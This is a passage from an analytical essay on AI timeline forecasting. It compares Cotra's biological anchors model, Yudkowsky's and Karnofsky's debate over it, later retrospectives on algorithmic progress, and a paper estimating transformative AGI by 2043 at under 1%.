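The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Carlsmith's best guess implies that a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in about thirty years. The lifetime figure is already 10,000 times that, which leaves a lot of room for machines that learn less efficiently than children.

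For the second part, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Developers' spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Multiplying these together gives the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for how well the software uses it:

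1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (algorithms) ≈ 2.5-fold a year

Cotra's model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 78% chance by 2100. Its median arrival date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra was more accurate about programming than her headline date suggests. In July 2020, code-completion tools were only "a little bit useful" for routine work. She thought developers could improve them with short training tasks that rewarded a model when its code ran without errors and passed its tests. Similar training on checkable tasks helped produce the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

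### Does the brain tell a forecaster anything?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that computation only seems like a better basis for comparison because we know less about how brains and computers use it.

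He was confident that someone who really understood minds could build one as powerful as a person's that used fewer operations per second than a brain does. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel, while a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. But the computation AI needs depends on how much its builders know, and nobody can graph what they will know in some future year or how much less hardware they will need because of it.

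Cotra's model includes a trend for better algorithms, which steadily halve the computation needed every few years. Yudkowsky replied that if this trend captured the effect of new ideas, developers could make up for missing ideas by adding a little hardware. They could then match the language model GPT-2 with methods from before the transformer by using only about twice the computation. He found this implausible, and Gundlach and colleagues later found a much larger advantage for the transformer, which supports him.

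Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken an upper bound for a prediction. The model describes one expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time anyone can afford it, someone will probably have used it or found a cheaper way, so the model's date is a soft upper bound. Cotra had made the same argument in her report, but she treated her numbers as a rough central estimate because other things could cause delays.

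Karnofsky also thought the comparison with energy failed. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation, unlike energy, had a record of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also argued about the date. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a rule that people always predict AI in thirty years, and noted that 2050 was exactly thirty years away. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the rule only loosely, and that "a few decades" had been a reasonable prediction for the past few decades. His own median was around 2060, while Yudkowsky expected AI earlier. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the writer Scott Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

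Karnofsky's defence works for the upper limit, since capable AI engineers appeared well before 2050. But a limit that may be decades too late isn't much use for planning. Yudkowsky was right to expect faster progress, though partly for the wrong reason. He expected a new approach to take over, and suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop producing worthwhile gains soon after GPT-3. Developers have since added a lot to that design, including training by trial and error, but they kept the neural networks and the enormous training runs.

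### Which input was wrong?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander revisited the forecast using John Crox's 2025 comparison of recent data with the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. The forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly close, although neither model allowed for longer training runs. The big error was in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200% a year.

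Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of programs that classify photographs. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early program had halved every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something nobody had built, but even 68% would have been far too low. Alexander thinks progress was slower on the old test, because the easy gains there were gone while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

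Small differences in a growth rate add up over such a long distance. Alexander describes the gap that the model had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. Three growth rates give very different dates:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, from Cotra's long-run assumptions | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold, the expected growth in Alexander's comparison | 22 | 2042 |
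| 10.7-fold, the measured growth | 12 | 2032 |

This is cruder than either model, but its result is close to theirs. Davidson's model originally gave 2043, and it gave 2030 when Crox put in the measured growth.

Alexander notes that 2030 matches what many people now expect. This agreement doesn't test the method, because 2030 hasn't arrived yet and the people who expect it have seen the same trends. The threefold gain is also uncertain, since other estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

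The choice of anchor mattered much less. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changed the result, because the very high and very low anchors cancelled each other out. He also thinks METR's tests have ruled out a horizon of seconds, since AI can already do tasks of that length without being transformative. The tests may not rule it out, because Cotra's horizon is the length of a training lesson, not of a job. In her example, a model could learn to handle customer service calls from lessons much shorter than a call.

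In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a problem that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had noticed with another input. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

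That conflicts with the rest of the model, in which algorithms improve every year. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had used these comparisons and concluded that training would take 10³⁵ FLOP. If the requirement halved every two and a half years, it would fall to about 4 × 10³² by 2020. But a forecaster who started with the same comparisons in 2020 would get 10³⁵ again. It's hard to say how much this affected Cotra's date, because her central estimate of run-time compute included only a tenfold penalty.

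The compute used to train the AI engineers of 2026 gives a rough check on Cotra's anchors. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, matching one of these models with 2020 methods would have taken up to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and at sixfold a year, up to 5 × 10³⁰. Both figures fall between her lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together got only 20% of the weight. This suggests that useful engineering needed much less training compute than most of the anchors implied, but it doesn't refute the higher ones, because Cotra was forecasting something more capable than a coding agent.

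### A forecast of less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, came to a far more sceptical conclusion. By transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a person costs. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each one given the ones before it, and multiplied:

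0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

These are, in order, inventing the algorithms, getting AI to learn faster than people, running it for under $25 an hour, building cheap robots, making enough chips and electricity, and avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depressions.

The lowest number, 16%, is for the running cost, and it depends on comparisons with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. They thought AGI was 80% likely to need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by no more than a factor of 100 within 15 years.

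Kimi K2.5 runs at 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, including attention. That is less than a millionth of the paper's brain estimate and well below even the wide range it gave as likely. The port of Bun cost about $165,000 and replaced what Sumner thought would have been 6,000 hours of work, which comes to $27.50 per hour replaced. That figure leaves out his own time, and porting software is only one kind of work. Still, an AI was already doing skilled engineering for close to the hourly price that the paper predicted AGI would probably still exceed in 2043.

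If the running cost were certain to fall far enough, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' overall estimate would rise only to 2.5%. The chip step would also become easier, since they say manufacturing is easy if AGI needs little hardware. Setting that step to 100% as well gives 5.4%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, and invite readers to substitute their own. Much of their pessimism is about learning, robots, regulation and war, and cheap coding agents provide little evidence about those.

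### Why did AI engineers arrive when they did?

Capable AI engineers arrived in about the decade when brain-scale hardware became cheap. That would be a surprising coincidence if the brain's computation had nothing to do with what an AI engineer needs. But one of these engineers can run on a few percent of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing power, which is hard to explain if parity is a precondition.

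Perhaps parity mattered directly because engineering takes about as much computation as a brain does, and AI engineers appeared once developers could afford to run them. If so, a working AI engineer should run at about the brain's rate, and developers shouldn't be able to reduce its computation much without ruining it. On Carlsmith's best guess of the brain's rate, Kimi K2.5 already contradicts this prediction. But on his lowest estimate, 10¹³ FLOP/s, the model runs at 0.6 to 2.6 times the brain's rate, depending on whether one counts attention, and the prediction holds very well.

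Computers fast enough to run an AI engineer had existed for decades, which is a problem for this explanation. The Department of Energy's supercomputer of 2000 did about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers could have a trillion bytes of memory, twice what Kimi K2.5 needs at half a byte per parameter. In principle, a machine like that could have run the model, though probably slowly, because its many processors would have had to exchange data constantly. But training Kimi K2.5 at 10¹³ FLOP/s would have taken about 19,000 years.

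This points to a second explanation, that cheap computation made the training and the experiments possible. It also accounts for the timing, because developers train AI on the same kind of chip that made brain-scale hardware cheap. Doing 10²⁶ FLOP in three months takes about 13,000 processors, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for one brain. At roughly $30,000 for an H100, the processors would cost about $400 million, or about $1 billion if they average 40% of their top speed. Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first supercomputer to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, cost more than $100 million, so 13,000 of them would have cost over a trillion dollars.

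If this explanation is right, progress in AI should depend on how much computation researchers can get, regardless of how much the brain uses. Moravec's history fits this prediction. From 1960 to 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but shrinking budgets kept most AI programs at about a million instructions per second, and the field made little progress. Chess was an exception. Computer companies donated their best machines, so chess programs kept improving. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-written rules when computers did 10 million instructions per second, and began learning typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 million.

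Lenat blamed the stagnation on missing knowledge, and Moravec's account can't rule that out. But language models got their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, so a shortage of computation may partly explain why the knowledge was missing. New ideas also seem to depend on computation. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's model, many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. A University of Chicago group, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

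The timing could also be chance, which is more likely than it seems. "Brain-scale" could mean anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and "cheap" could mean a government supercomputer or a $1,000 graphics card. A supercomputer reached 10¹³ FLOP/s around 2000. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ FLOP/s around 2041. Someone could therefore have counted almost any arrival date between 2000 and 2041 as a match with the brain.

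The best way to separate these explanations is to track how much computation a good AI engineer needs to run. If parity matters directly, that amount should stop falling somewhere near the brain's. If training and experiments were the obstacle, it can keep falling far below that, even while the first system to reach each new level of ability still needs an enormous training run. Chance implies nothing about run-time or training compute, so it would be hard to refute, but an AI engineer that ran well at 10¹¹ FLOP/s would be strong evidence that parity doesn't matter directly.
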